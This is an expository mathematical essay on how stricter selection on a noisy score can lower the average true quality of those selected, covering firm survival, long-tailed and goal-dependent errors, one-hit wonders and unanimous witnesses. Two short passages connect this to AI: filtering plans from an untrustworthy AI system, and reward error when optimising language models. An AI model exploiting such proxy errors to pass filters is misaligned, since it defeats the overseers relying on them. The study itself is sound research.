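Selection often happens in rounds, with the lowest performers dropping out each time. *When More Selection is Worse* (Denrell, Liu and Le Mens, 2017) simulates an industry of 50 firms. Each firm has high skill (1) or low skill (0) with equal probability, and its performance is its skill plus luck. In every period, the 10% of firms with the lowest performance leave, and new firms with newly drawn skill and luck replace them. Each curve in the paper is an average of 10,000 simulations.

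In one pair of simulations, each firm draws its luck once, on entry, and keeps it for life. With normally distributed luck, the share of skilled firms rises over the 100 periods. With luck from a Cauchy distribution (a t-distribution with one degree of freedom), the share rises at first and then declines to near the original 50%, so firms that have survived 100 periods are less likely to be skilled than firms that have survived 20. In a second pair, every firm draws new luck each period, and the share of skilled firms rises throughout with both kinds of luck.

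In the Cauchy example, if a large group loses its worst 10% in each period and nobody joins, the skilled share starts to decline after roughly nine or ten periods. By then, 37.5% of the group remains and about two thirds of the survivors are skilled. The skilled share falls to 59% after 20 periods and 53% after 30.

Redrawing luck each period removes the reversal because each period is then a new test. When luck is fixed, a firm that clears the latest bar must have cleared all the earlier, lower ones, so its survival shows only that its one score is above the latest bar. If the bars are at 1 and then at 10, the skilled share is 67% after the first and 53% after the second. When luck is redrawn, each pass is separate evidence, so the odds multiply. Passing the bar at 1 makes the odds of skill 2 to 1, and passing the bar at 10 multiplies them by 1.11, which raises the skilled share from 67%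 to 69%. The second test is weak, but a skilled firm is always at least slightly more likely to pass it, so passing it still raises the odds of skill.

With redrawn luck, survivors don't carry their old luck forward, so the cut-off for the worst tenth also never becomes extreme. In the Cauchy case, it stays between −3.08 and −2.08, whatever the mix of skill. Each period multiplies a survivor's odds of being skilled by between 1.03 and 1.05, which compounds to more than a factor of five over 50 periods.

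For fixed luck, Denrell and colleagues prove that the outcome depends on the hazard function of the luck, h(x) = g(x)/G(x). This is the rate at which a rising bar removes the cases that have survived so far. A skilled firm at bar t has luck of t − 1, and an unskilled firm at the same bar has luck of t, so their removal rates are h(t − 1) and h(t). The odds of skill among the survivors are G(t − 1)/G(t), and

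d/dt log[G(t − 1)/G(t)] = h(t) − h(t − 1).

If the hazard function always increases, as it does for normally distributed luck, a rising bar removes unskilled firms faster than skilled ones. The Cauchy's hazard function rises and then falls. When the bar moves from 0 to 0.1, it removes about 6% of the unskilled firms still present and 2% of the skilled ones. When it moves from 5 to 5.1, it removes about 1.9% of the unskilled and 2.4% of the skilled. By then, the unskilled survivors are very lucky firms, and they tend to be further above the bar than the skilled firms, which needed less luck to clear it.

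The same paper also proves that the skilled share returns all the way to 50% if and only if the luck is long-tailed. With light-tailed luck, the share can still fall part of the way. One example is the inverse Gaussian, a skewed distribution of positive values, which Denrell and colleagues list among those whose hazard function eventually decreases. It is light-tailed, because its extreme values become rare exponentially fast, but it is not log-concave. When its mean and shape parameters both equal 1, three quarters of the cases above a bar at 1 are skilled, and the share declines towards 62% as the bar rises. A selector who knows that errors are light-tailed, but not whether they are log-concave, therefore cannot rule out a reversal.

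The decline survives several changes to the model. In the simulations it still appears when

- luck accumulates from period to period and enough firms leave each time;
- the effect of past luck fades slowly;
- new firms copy survivors with 70% or even 90% probability;
- survival is a matter of chance that depends strongly enough on performance;
- nobody leaves, but the better performers grow by 10% per period and the others shrink by 10%, so that the skill in question is weighted by market share.

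The effect disappears when every firm above a fixed cut-off survives. If each firm's luck persists, the cut-off removes no more firms after the first round, so the performance needed to survive never rises into the range where skill stops mattering. The cut-off rises when firms compete for a limited number of places.

Denrell and colleagues call their formal model a toy that hardly matches any natural setting. They also point out that average performance rises the whole time, so an investor whose only goal is performance has no reason to object. The decline matters to someone who studies the oldest firms to learn about good management, because she may learn little from them except that they were lucky early.

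### When the average returns to where it began

When skill has only two levels, an error with a long tail is enough to bring average skill back to its starting point. If the goal can take arbitrarily high values, the result also depends on whether the error or the goal has the longer tail. Suppose the goal and the error are independent and have the same distribution, however long its tail. By symmetry, each has an expected value of u/2 at score u (as long as that expectation exists), so m(u) rises steadily.

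Kwa and Thomas (2023), in *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*, prove a theorem about this contest. Let V and X be independent, and let V have a finite mean. Then π(t) returns to E[V] as t grows if two conditions hold:

- The error is subexponential. This is slightly stronger than having a long tail, and it means that when the sum of two independent errors is extremely large, the reason is almost always that one of them is.
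- The goal has a lighter tail than the error by more than a linear factor, so that P(X > t)/P(V > t) grows faster than t itself.

Their proof writes the mean above the bar as

π(t) = ∫ v p(v) G(t − v) dv / ∫ p(v) G(t − v) dv,

where G(x) is again the chance that the error exceeds x. It then splits the range of v into four regions, using a distance d that grows with t, but very slowly.

1. For v below −d, the goal is very low, which is rare to begin with, and such a case needs an even larger error to pass. This region contributes almost nothing.
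2. For v between −d and d, the error's tail is so flat that G(t − v) is nearly equal to G(t). Each goal keeps the relative weight that it had in the population, so this region supplies the average E[V].
3. For v between d and t − d, the case passes through a fairly large goal combined with a fairly large error. With subexponential errors, one very large value is far more likely than two fairly large ones, so this region vanishes too.
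4. For v above t − d, the goal does nearly all the work. The second condition makes such cases so rare that they don't affect the average.

The linear factor accounts for the fourth region, where each case has a goal value of about t or more. Suppose that P(X > t) = 1/t², so that the error exceeds 100 once in 10,000 cases. If the goal has the tail 1/t⁴, its mean is 1.33, and the average above a bar at 100 is about 1.35. A goal tail of 1/t^2.5 is still lighter than the error's, but only by a factor of √t. About one accepted case in eleven then has a goal above 100, and these cases raise the group's average to roughly 17. As the bar rises, such cases become rarer among the accepted, but their goal values increase fast enough that π(t) grows without limit. Andrade and Omey express the same requirement by comparing the goal's tail with the error's density. This comparison includes the linear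 factor because the density of a power-law tail falls faster than the tail probability by one power of t.

The theorem treats goal and error symmetrically, so it also applies with the two swapped. If the goal's tail is heavier than the error's by more than a linear factor, and the corresponding conditions hold, then the expected error returns to its ordinary value at very high scores, and those scores come almost entirely from the goal.

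Kwa and Thomas also prove a converse for errors with very light tails. If P(X > t + c)/P(X > t) goes to zero for every positive c, as it does for normal error, then π(t) grows without limit for any goal that has a finite mean and no upper bound. For any level c, cases whose goal is below c pass with probability at most P(X > t − c), while cases whose goal is above c + 1 pass with probability at least P(X > t − c − 1). The ratio of these bounds goes to zero, so cases below c eventually make up a negligible share of those accepted. Extremely low values among them can't keep the average down either, because a higher threshold favours the better cases. The average therefore eventually exceeds every level c. If the goal has a maximum, the average approaches it by the same argument.

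Errors with exponential tails fall between the two results. When skill is 0 or 1 and the error has the Laplace distribution from the last section, the share of skilled cases above the bar stays at 73% for any bar of 1 or higher.

### Whether "catastrophic" is the right word

Kwa and Thomas call the return to E[V] catastrophic, which fits in the narrow sense that selection loses everything it had gained. The word echoes "catastrophic forgetting", the machine-learning term for a network that loses its ability at one task while it learns another. But the loss only puts the selector back where she started. With independent error, selection can't do worse than a random draw, so someone might even read the theorem as a safety guarantee.

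How bad the loss is depends on E[V], the average value of the goal before selection. The employer who hires from the top 3% pays to test about thirty candidates per hire and gets a skilled share of 53%, when a bar at 1 would have given her 67%. That is wasteful, but few people would call it catastrophic. If the cases are plans from a capable but untrustworthy AI system, a random plan may itself be dangerous, and a filter that leaves E[V] unchanged has failed at its purpose. The theorem does not specify E[V], so a selector cannot use it to tell which situation they are in. To most readers, "catastrophic" suggests an outcome far below E[V], which requires an error that depends on the goal.

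### Power-law errors and the top 1%

El-Mhamdi and Hoang study power-law errors, whose density is proportional to x^(−β) above some minimum. With a goal spread evenly between 0 and 1 and β = 3.5, they plot the average goal value among the top fraction α, ranked by the proxy, as α shrinks. This average rises, then falls sharply, and ends at the value it has without selection, as Kwa and Thomas's theorem implies.

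Their strong Goodhart's law concerns only the correlation inside the accepted share, and the correlation across the whole population can still be almost 1. The negative correlation is also temporary. In their plot, the correlation starts near 1, drops below zero as selection tightens, and then climbs back towards zero. They write that maximising the measure becomes harmful to the goal, but they mean harmful compared with a looser cutoff. The goal's average in the accepted share never falls below that of a random draw.

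The correlation turns negative because of how far large errors overshoot. If a power-law error is at least x, it exceeds x by x/(β − 2) on average. A case with goal g needs an error of at least m − g to pass a bar at m, so for high bars its expected score, given that it passes, is

m + (m − g)/(β − 2).

Among accepted cases, the expected overshoot (how far the score exceeds the cutoff) is smaller for better cases. Worse cases needed larger errors to be accepted, and when errors have long tails, a larger required error means a larger expected overshoot. The worst accepted cases therefore tend to have the highest scores. With exponential error, the expected overshoot is the same for every case, so the correlation between score and goal among the accepted is exactly zero. With β near 4 and a very small error, that correlation can be as low as −½.

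If the goal also follows a power law, with density proportional to g^(−γ), the reversal may come very late. For γ = 7, β = 3.5 and a small error, it begins only when the selector accepts about one case in four million. El-Mhamdi and Hoang state that the correlation among the top cases is eventually negative whenever the error has the thicker tail, meaning that γ is greater than β. Their formula supports this only when γ exceeds β by more than 1. With γ = 4.5 and β = 4, the constant they describe as positive is negative, so the correlation is positive. This boundary matches the linear factor in Kwa and Thomas's theorem. When γ exceeds β by less than 1, π(t) keeps growing and there is no eventual reversal.

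They also computed the average for log-normal error and an evenly spread goal. It seemed to rise, fall and then rise again to a new high, although they caution that the computation may be unreliable. Even if the second rise is real, the average must eventually return to one half, because log-normal error is subexponential and the goal is bounded.

Their best-known figure concerns how good a proxy must be for strict selection to be safe. As a rule of thumb, they suggest that a selector accept a share of cases no smaller than about ε, the standard deviation of the error divided by that of the goal. If the error is independent of the goal, ε equals √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the population correlation between score and goal. By this rule, a selector should accept at least 49% of cases when the correlation is 0.9, and at least 14% when it is 0.99. Selecting the top 1% safely requires a correlation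 of 0.99995.

These numbers are too strict for the example behind them. The standard deviation of a goal spread evenly between 0 and 1 is 1/√12, and in scaling the error El-Mhamdi and Hoang multiply by √12 where they should divide. The best share can be worked out directly. Let σ be the standard deviation of the error. Among cases with error x, those with a goal of at least t − x pass a bar at t. They make up a share y = 1 − t + x of the cases with that error, and on average their goals fall short of the maximum by y/2. Averaging over all errors, the accepted share α is the mean of y, and the total shortfall is half the mean of y², which is (α² + σ²)/2. The shortfall per accepted case is therefore

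(α² + σ²)/(2α) = α/2 + σ²/(2α).

As the selector becomes stricter, the first term shrinks and the second grows. Their sum is smallest when α = σ. The formula is an approximation for small errors, and it applies only while the bar is low enough that some cases pass at every size of error. Selecting the top 1% is best when σ = 0.01, which means a population correlation of 0.9994. This is less extreme than 0.99995, but still far higher than most tests achieve.

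Selecting more strictly than the best share lowers the average goal only gradually. With σ = 0.01 and β = 5, the average goal peaks at 0.990 when the top 1% of cases are accepted. It falls to 0.980 in the top 0.1% and about 0.83 in the top millionth, compared with 0.5 for a random draw. The correlation between proxy and goal among the accepted cases turns negative before the peak, once fewer than about 2.3% are accepted. In this example, a selector who loosened her bar as soon as she saw a negative correlation would therefore lower the average goal.

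## Rare large errors and mixed populations

A reversal can happen without long-tailed errors. An error with a fixed maximum size is light-tailed, but if most cases have almost no error and a few have a very large one, those few can account for most of the high scores and make a strict cutoff useless.

### A near-perfect bar and a useless one

Lagziel and Lehrer prove that, for any goal that varies within a bounded range, raising the bar can lower the average goal value of the accepted cases. For any target average below the maximum, however close to it, there is a symmetric, independent error with which the accepted cases reach that target at one bar but only the population average, E[V], at a higher bar. The variance of this error can be tiny.

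Suppose the goal is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the error is 0 with probability 0.98, +1 with probability 0.01 and −1 with probability 0.01.

| Bar | Share accepted | Accepted cases with an error of +1 | Mean goal of the accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 2% | 0.745 |
| 0.9 | 10.8% | 9% | 0.908 |
| 0.99 | 2.0% | 51% | 0.745 |
| 1 | 1.0% | 100% | 0.500 |
| 1.5 | 0.5% | 100% | 0.750 |
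| 1.9 | 0.1% | 100% | 0.950 |

The proof follows the second and fourth rows. At a bar of 0.9, two groups pass. Accurately scored cases with goals above 0.9 make up 9.8% of the population and have an average goal of 0.95. All the cases with an error of +1 also pass, making up 1% of the population with an average goal of 0.5. Together, the two groups average 0.908. At a bar of 1, only the second group remains, and it is a random sample of the population because the error is independent of the goal.

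The mean goal value above the lower bar approaches 1 as the large errors become rarer and the bar moves closer to 1. If errors of +1 and −1 each occur once in 10,000 cases, the mean is 0.990 above a bar of 0.99 but still 0.500 above a bar of 1. The correlation between score and goal in the whole population is then 0.9988. If some cases have exactly the maximum goal value, the proof uses errors slightly larger than the goal's range and sets the higher bar equal to the error size, so accurately scored cases cannot reach it.

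The last two rows of the table show something the theorem does not cover. Every case scoring above 1 has the same error, so the score again ranks these cases perfectly, and the top 0.1% have a higher average goal value than the top 10.8%. Whenever goal and error both have a maximum, a score near the highest possible requires a goal value near its maximum. The average goal value therefore recovers at the very top, but not when a long-tailed error outweighs a bounded goal.

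The example uses three separate error values for convenience. Lagziel and Lehrer also give a continuous version, in which the error is usually spread evenly over a narrow interval around zero and occasionally over a wide one. If the error is within ±0.05 in 98% of cases and between 0.05 and 1 in size in the other 2%, raising the bar from 1 to 1.05 lowers the mean goal among those selected from 0.89 to 0.68. This error is symmetric, and small errors are more likely than large ones.

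The stricter bar can also be riskier for a lender. When the average among accepted cases is close to the maximum, those cases cannot vary much. Lagziel and Lehrer point out that raising the bar to the point where it is useless restores the population's full variation. In the table, the standard deviation of the goal among accepted cases rises from 0.16 at a bar of 0.9 to 0.29 at a bar of 1.

### Limits on the loss

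Lagziel and Lehrer prove two limits on how raising the bar can lower the average goal value of the selected cases. First, it cannot lower the average while the bar stays below E[V] plus the lowest possible error, because every case removed has a goal value below E[V] and the remaining cases have an average of at least E[V]. Second, it can never lower the average by more than the difference between the highest and lowest possible errors.

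These limits are more useful when the largest errors are small. With errors of ±1, the first limit covers only bars below −0.5, which reject at most one case in 200. The second allows a loss of 2, which is more than any possible loss on a goal that runs from 0 to 1. If the rare errors are ±0.1, every increase in the bar up to 0.4 is safe, and no increase can lower the mean by more than 0.2. The actual loss is smaller. When the bar rises from 0.99 to 1, the mean among cases above it falls from 0.99 to 0.95.

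A selector can therefore protect herself by knowing the largest possible error in her measurement. Knowing the typical error doesn't help, because the loss can be large even if 98% of measurements have no error.

### From averages to whole distributions

Even if a stricter bar lowers the selected group's average on the goal, a selector who mainly wants to avoid very bad cases might still prefer it. Under Milgrom's standard for better news, the better group must be at least as likely as the other to exceed every level of the goal, so even this selector would have no reason to prefer the other group. Economists call this first-order stochastic dominance.

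The reversal that Chambers and Healy proved in 2011 meets this standard. For any bounded range, a single error distribution produces the reversal for every distribution of the goal on that range. Heinsalu extends the result to thresholds, using the construction that turns a density into a second score. When the goal lies between 0 and 1, the error in his first score has density 1 − 2x/3 for x between 0 and 1, and 1/3 for x between 1 and 2.

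A case with goal value v scores 2 only if its error is 2 − v. That error has density 1/3 for every v, so a score of 2 gives no information about v. A case scores 1 only if its error is 1 − v, which has density 1/3 + 2v/3. This density is 1 for the best possible case (v = 1) and 1/3 for the worst (v = 0), so a score of 1 is evidence for a higher v, whatever the population. If half the cases have a goal value of 1 and half have 0, a case that scores 1 has a 75% chance of being the better kind, and a case that scores 2 has a 50% chance.

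Heinsalu's second score, for thresholds, also depends on large errors. Its error is spread evenly between 0 and 1 in two thirds of cases and is 2 in the rest.

With a small adjustment, Lagziel and Lehrer's error distribution is nearly as general. If the rare errors are ±1.02, a bar at 1.02 accepts only a random sample of the population, while a bar at 0.98 accepts the same sample plus accurately scored cases of at least 0.98. For any goal between 0 and 1 that sometimes reaches 0.98 and sometimes falls short of it, the group accepted at the lower bar dominates the group accepted at the higher one. Chambers and Healy add that the reversal can also occur between two exact scores when the error has a single peak.

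Heinsalu also identifies conditions under which no lower score can dominate a higher one. The goal must be able to take every value in an interval, and one of three things must hold:

- the error's range is no wider than the goal's;
- the goal has no upper limit, but the error has a lower one;
- the goal has no lower limit, but the error has an upper one.

In each case, a higher score either allows some very good cases that the lower score rules out, or rules out some very bad cases that the lower score allows. This prevents dominance, but the average can still fall. If the goal is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and errors of +0.5 and −0.5 each occur with probability 0.01, the error's range is as wide as the goal's. The mean goal among accepted cases is 0.94 with a bar of 0.9 and 0.75 with a bar of 1. But about 1% of the cases accepted by the lower bar have goals between 0.4 and 0.5, while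 the higher bar accepts none that low. A selector who cares only about avoiding goals below 0.5 should therefore choose the higher bar.

His most general result is the reverse of the guarantee for log-concave errors. It applies when the goal has a maximum and the error is independent of the goal and has a log-convex density, meaning that the slope of the density's logarithm never decreases. Once a score is high enough that any goal value could have produced it, a still higher score is never evidence of a higher goal value.

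Some light-tailed errors have a log-convex density. Suppose errors are exponentially distributed, with a mean of 0.1 in 90% of cases and 1 in the other 10%, and the goal is 0 or 1 with equal odds. The chance that the goal is 1 is 99.6% at a score of 1, 84% at a score of 1.5 and 73% at a score of 2. Either exponential distribution alone would keep this chance constant at scores above 1, so the fall comes from mixing them.

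### Reliable and unreliable cases in one pile

Mixed populations are a common source of rare large errors. Some of a school's applicants may have references from careful teachers, and others from family friends. One fund manager's record may rest on hundreds of small trades, and another's on one large bet.

Suppose the goal is normal with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. In 90% of cases the error is normal with a standard deviation of 0.5, and in the other 10% it is normal with a standard deviation of 3. The selector doesn't know which cases are which.

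| Score or bar | Mean goal at exactly this score | Share scoring at least this | Unreliable cases among those | Mean goal of those |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.76 | 20.5% | 18% | 1.11 |
| 2 | 1.41 | 5.9% | 44% | 1.26 |
| 3 | 1.40 | 2.0% | 84% | 0.82 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.0% | 99% | 0.59 |
| 5 | 0.51 | 0.6% | 99.9% | 0.64 |

Within each group, the expected goal value always rises with the score, by 0.8 per point in the reliable group and 0.1 in the unreliable one. But as the score rises from 2 to 4, a case becomes much more likely to be unreliable, so the selector has to discount its score much more heavily. The expected goal value across both groups peaks at about 1.55, near a score of 2.5, and then falls. It starts to rise again once nearly all the cases are unreliable, but only by about 0.1 per point, so it doesn't return to 1.55 until the score reaches about 15.

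In *Top performers are not the most impressive when extreme performance indicates unreliability*, Denrell and Liu (2012) trace the unreliability to self-reinforcing success. In their model, a person's results depend on ability and on how strongly early success feeds later success. The strength of this feedback varies more between people than ability does, so the very best results tend to come from people whose early luck was strongly reinforced. People in the tier just below have the highest expected ability and future performance.

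In a simple example, half the people succeed at a task with probability 0.6 and half with probability 0.4, and everyone makes ten attempts. For 90% of people, the attempts are independent. For the other 10%, every later outcome matches the first, perhaps because an early success brings money and attention. Someone with nine successes must have had independent attempts, and has a 96% chance of being one of the more able people. Someone with ten successes probably had attempts that all followed the first, so their chance of being one of the more able is only 62%.

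The bottom of the scale has the same problem. Someone with one success in ten attempts has a 4% chance of having high ability, while someone with no successes has a 38% chance, so a complete failure is weaker evidence of low ability than a near-complete one. A selector who hires the successful does best in this example by requiring at least seven successes, in which case 82% of those accepted have high ability. Requiring at least nine lowers that share to 71%.

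Poor forecasters can look good for a similar reason. *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (Denrell and Fang, 2010) uses a formal model to show that someone who correctly predicts an extreme event, such as a big hit, may be a poor forecaster. Suppose that one product in 100 becomes a hit. Careful forecasters predict a hit only on overwhelming evidence, so they identify 5% of the hits and raise no false alarms. Reckless forecasters predict a hit for a random 30% of all products. If the two kinds are equally common, 86% of those who predict a given hit are reckless. Yet careful forecasters are correct for 99% of all products, compared with 70% for reckless ones.

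### One-hit wonders

Liu looked for the same pattern in pop music and described the results in *Huge success in business is largely based on luck*, published in The Conversation. He analysed how well the next single did for 8,297 acts that appeared in the US Billboard 100 between 1980 and 2008. Acts that reached the top 20 could expect their next single to peak only between about 40 and 45. Acts that had peaked between 22 and 30 had the best predicted follow-up.

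By these figures, if a record label tightened its requirement from a top-30 single to a top-20 single, the follow-ups it got would chart worse on average, because the acts it turned away would have done better on average than those it kept. But a follow-up's chart position depends on luck and promotion as well as talent, and the average depends on how the analyst treats acts that never chart again. The pattern fits Denrell and Liu's explanation, but it would also appear if top-20 songs were more often novelties whose success nobody could repeat.

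*Underdogs and One-hit Wonders* (Denrell, Liu and Maslach, 2022) studies how the order of successes and failures affects what they reveal about an agent's quality. In its two-period model, half the agents are high quality and half are low quality. High-quality agents succeed in the first period with probability 0.6 and low-quality agents with probability 0.4. A success brings resources that raise these probabilities to 0.7 and 0.595 in the second period, while a failure lowers them to 0.5 and 0.05.

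| Record | Chance of high quality |
|---|---|
| Failure, failure | 26% |
| Success, failure | 53% |
| Failure, success | 87% |
| Success, success | 64% |

After a first success, almost anyone can succeed again, so a second success adds little information. After a first failure, high-quality agents are ten times as likely to succeed as low-quality ones, so a success then is strong evidence of high quality and more than makes up for the failure.

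So the relationship reverses even for an evaluator who only counts successes. Agents with one success have a 66% chance of being high quality, compared with 64% for those with two. (Denrell and colleagues give 70% for one success, but that is the unweighted average of the two middle rows, and a success followed by a failure is more common than the reverse.) Requiring two successes instead of at least one also lowers the share of high-quality agents among those accepted, from 65% to 64%.

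A one-hit wonder can even be worse than someone who has never succeeded. Suppose that the first-period chances are the same, but success now raises the second-period chances to 0.9 for high-quality people and 0.5 for low-quality people, while failure lowers them to 0.15 and 0.05. Someone who succeeds and then fails has a 23% chance of being high quality, compared with 37% for someone who fails twice. A second failure is weak evidence of low quality because almost everyone fails without resources, whereas failing with plentiful resources is strong evidence.

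Success after a failure can be more impressive than two successes only if resources help weak agents proportionally more than strong ones. If resources help both in the same proportion, a success is equally strong evidence whatever resources an agent has, and two successes are always the better record. Two successes are also always better if a failure doesn't reduce an agent's resources.

To test the idea, the three used data from Music Lab, an online experiment that Matthew Salganik and colleagues published in 2006. Participants could listen to 48 songs and download those they liked. Some chose without knowing other people's choices, and a song's share of their downloads served as the measure of its quality. Others were split into eight separate "worlds" of about 700 people each, where the site listed songs in order of popularity so far.

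In these worlds, songs with a larger share of downloads, whether final or among the first 30 participants, were of higher quality. But among songs with the same final share, those with a larger early share were of lower quality. An early share ten percentage points higher went with quality about 0.3 points lower, compared with an average song quality of 2.1 points. The relationship stayed negative for every definition of "early" tested, from the first 6 participants to the first 650, although it was no longer statistically significant after about 500.

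The experiment supports the claim that early luck inflates later success. It rules out extra effort after a bad start as an alternative explanation, because the songs stayed the same throughout. It doesn't show that the most popular songs were worse than slightly less popular ones, because the regressions fit straight lines, which cannot reveal a dip at the top. Adding the early share raised the proportion of variation explained only slightly, from 31% to 32%.

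Their other data cover Canadian players in the National Hockey League. The roughly 7.5% who had not played in the Canadian junior league scored more points and earned more than those who had. Denrell and colleagues acknowledge that the setback of missing the junior league may have motivated these players, and that the data leave out everyone who gave up.

### When agreement is too good to be true

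Mixed populations also arise when the score counts pieces of evidence that may share a fault. *Too good to be true* (Gunn et al., 2016) describes how unanimous evidence can lower confidence in a conclusion, because a broken process may be more likely than a working one to produce perfect agreement.

One of their cases is a police identity parade. To work it with round numbers, suppose that the suspect is guilty with probability one half. Each witness independently picks out a guilty suspect with probability 0.6 and an innocent one with probability 0.1. But in 1% of parades something gives the suspect away, and every witness picks him whether or not he is guilty. If n witnesses all pick him, the odds of guilt are

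(0.99 × 0.6ⁿ + 0.01) / (0.99 × 0.1ⁿ + 0.01).

| Witnesses, all in agreement | Chance of guilt |
|---|---|
| 1 | 85% |
| 2 | 95% |
| 3 | 95% |
| 4 | 93% |
| 5 | 90% |
| 10 | 62% |
| 20 | 50% |

Confidence in the suspect's guilt peaks when three witnesses agree. Good witnesses would miss a guilty suspect 40% of the time, so ten of them would all identify him in only about six parades in 1,000. A faulty parade produces agreement every time. Once ten witnesses agree, a fault is the likelier explanation, and their agreement is weak evidence of guilt.

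With ten witnesses, one dissenter therefore strengthens the case against the suspect. If nine of the ten pick the suspect, the suspect is almost certainly guilty, because a faulty identity parade would have led all ten to make the same choice. A detective who acts when at least five of the ten pick the suspect is right 99% of the time, while one who requires all ten is right 62% of the time.

### How common such reversals are

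Lagziel and Lehrer prove that for every bounded goal, some error produces a reversal. They chose the error in the proof to have that effect, so the theorem doesn't show how often real measurements have errors like it. Chambers and Healy's result is stronger because the same error causes a reversal for every goal on the range, but they also designed that error.

Another of Lagziel and Lehrer's results applies to errors that were not designed to produce a reversal. If the goal and the error each take only finitely many values, and the error's range is wider than the gap between the two highest goal values, a reversal occurs, though the errors may first need to be shrunk slightly to break ties. Suppose that the goal is 0 or 1 with equal odds and the error is +0.6 or −0.6 with equal odds. A bar at 0.4 accepts three quarters of cases, two thirds of which have a goal of 1. Raising the bar to 0.5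 removes the cases with a goal of 1 and an error of −0.6, and the proportion drops to one half. With errors of ±0.4, every case with a goal of 1 scores higher than every case with a goal of 0, so there is no reversal.

The result doesn't establish how large reversals are, even though it makes them sound almost universal. The fall in the example is large because a quarter of all cases have the same score. When errors take many closely spaced values, raising the bar one step removes only a few cases, and the fall may be too small to matter.

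For rare large errors, it is better to compare their frequency with the share of cases the selector accepts. Suppose a share q of cases have an upward error large enough to put them above any cutoff she would consider, and she accepts a share α of all cases. Then q/α of the cases she accepts are a random draw from the population. If q is 1 in 10,000, a university that admits the top 20% of applicants can ignore the problem, because only one admission in 2,000 is random. For someone who selects the top 1 in 5,000, half the choices are random.

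She is unlikely to discover these upward errors in a pilot study. A trial on 1,000 cases has a 90% chance of containing none of them, and the score would then look almost perfect.

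## Errors that depend on the goal

When the error is independent of the goal, even the strictest threshold leaves the selector no worse off than a random draw. The argument for that floor used independence at only one step, to show that a better case is at least as likely to pass as a worse one. If the error depends on the goal, a case with goal v passes a bar at t with probability

p(v) = P(X ≥ t − v | V = v).

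A case with a higher v needs a smaller error to be accepted, but the distribution of errors may also change with v. If large errors become rare quickly enough as v rises, the acceptance probability p(v) falls, and the average V among accepted cases can drop below E[V].

For example, suppose half of all proposals are good (V = 1) and half are bad (V = 0). A good proposal always scores exactly 1, while a bad one scores 2 or −2 with equal probability. The errors average zero for both kinds. If we accept proposals that score at least 1, we accept three quarters of them, and two thirds of those are good. Raising the threshold to 2 leaves one quarter of the proposals, all of them bad.

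Some errors that depend on the goal are harmless. An exam with a maximum mark of 100 can't overrate a candidate who deserves 100, so its error depends on the goal. But the cap doesn't change anyone's chance of reaching a given pass mark, so the floor still holds. The floor fails only if some better cases are less likely to pass than some worse ones.

### Noisier scores for worse cases

Kwa, who proved the theorem about long-tailed errors with Thomas, also asked whether light tails are enough for safety when the error can depend on the goal. If the goal has no upper limit, and the error is light-tailed and averages zero at every value of the goal, does π(t) grow without limit, as it does when goal and error are independent and normal?

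His counterexample shows that it need not. The goal has a standard normal distribution. The error is normal with variance 4 when the goal is between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. The table compares this with the same noise applied at every value of the goal, and with noise applied only when the goal is between −2 and −1.

| Bar | Mean goal above the bar: all cases noisy | Only goals from −1 to 1 noisy | Only goals from −2 to −1 noisy |
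|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.74 | 1.26 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 1.57 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 0.34 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.32 | −0.97 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.36 | −1.26 |
| 10 | 2.09 | 0.57 | −1.22 |
| Limit | none | 1 | −1 |

Kwa guessed that the average in his example returns to 0, the population mean, but the limit is 1. At a high bar t, a case with a goal above 1 passes only if the goal itself is at least t, which has a probability of roughly e^(−t²/2). A noisy case with goal v needs an error of t − v, which has a probability of roughly e^(−(t − v)²/8). This is far larger, so nearly all the accepted cases are noisy ones. Expanding the square gives

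(t − v)²/8 = t²/8 − tv/4 + v²/8.

The first term is the same for every case, while the second gives a case with goal v an extra weight of e^(tv/4). As t rises, the weight shifts towards the highest goals in the noisy range. At a bar of 100, goals near 1 have about eleven times the weight of goals near 0.9, and the average goal is 0.96.

The guarantee still fails after the correction, because an average that stops at 1 is bounded. With noise everywhere, a case with a goal of 2 can reach a score of 10 through an error of 8, but in Kwa's example such a case is always scored accurately. Kwa concludes that the success of selection with independent normal errors is fragile, because it requires the proxy to overrate excellent cases as much as mediocre ones. Removing the noise from the extreme cases does harm only under strict selection, however. At a bar of 1, it raises the average from 0.49 to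 0.74.

In Kwa's example, the average accepted case never falls below the random-draw average of 0, but in the variant in the last column it does. As the bar rises, the average approaches the top of the noisy range, so if that range lies below the population mean, the average ends up below it too. In the variant, a bar at 2 accepts 2.9% of cases and works very well. A bar at 4 accepts one case in 1,800, and the average accepted case is almost one standard deviation worse than a random one. Credit ratings might behave this way if weak borrowers tended to have short credit histories, which made their ratings erratic.

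*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies training language models with a penalty for moving away from the original model. It finds that when the reward's error is light-tailed, loosening the penalty lets the best policies reach arbitrarily high utility. The examples above show that, at least under threshold selection, a guarantee of this kind requires more than light-tailed error at each value of the goal.

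### Large errors that come with low values

The errors in Kwa's example have the same spread throughout the noisy range. Majka and El-Mhamdi analyse a model in which the error tends to grow as the goal shrinks. The goal v is exponentially distributed with mean 1, so its density is e^(−v) for v ≥ 0. In the simplest version, the error is 1 plus an exponentially distributed amount with rate v, which has mean 1/v. The average error is therefore 1.5 when the goal is 2 and 101 when the goal is 0.01.

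The expected goal among cases with an error above x takes three steps:

1. A case with goal v has an error above x with probability e^(−v(x − 1)).
2. Multiplying by the density of the goal gives e^(−v) · e^(−v(x − 1)) = e^(−vx).
3. Adding this up over all v gives 1/x, which is the share of cases with an error above x. Dividing by that share gives the density x·e^(−vx), an exponential distribution with mean 1/x.

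Cases with errors above 100 therefore have an expected goal value of 0.01. The error is light-tailed at every value of the goal but long-tailed in the population as a whole, because the error's tail decays very slowly in cases with the lowest goal values.

A selector sees the score and not the error, so a large goal can still carry a case over a low bar.

| Bar | Share accepted | Mean goal of the accepted |
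|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 1.00 |
| 2 | 91% | 1.06 |
| 3 | 62% | 1.13 |
| 4 | 38% | 1.01 |
| 5 | 25% | 0.71 |
| 10 | 10% | 0.12 |
| 100 | 1% | 0.01 |

Removing the lowest-scoring third of cases helps slightly, but a selector who accepts only the highest-scoring quarter would do better to choose at random.

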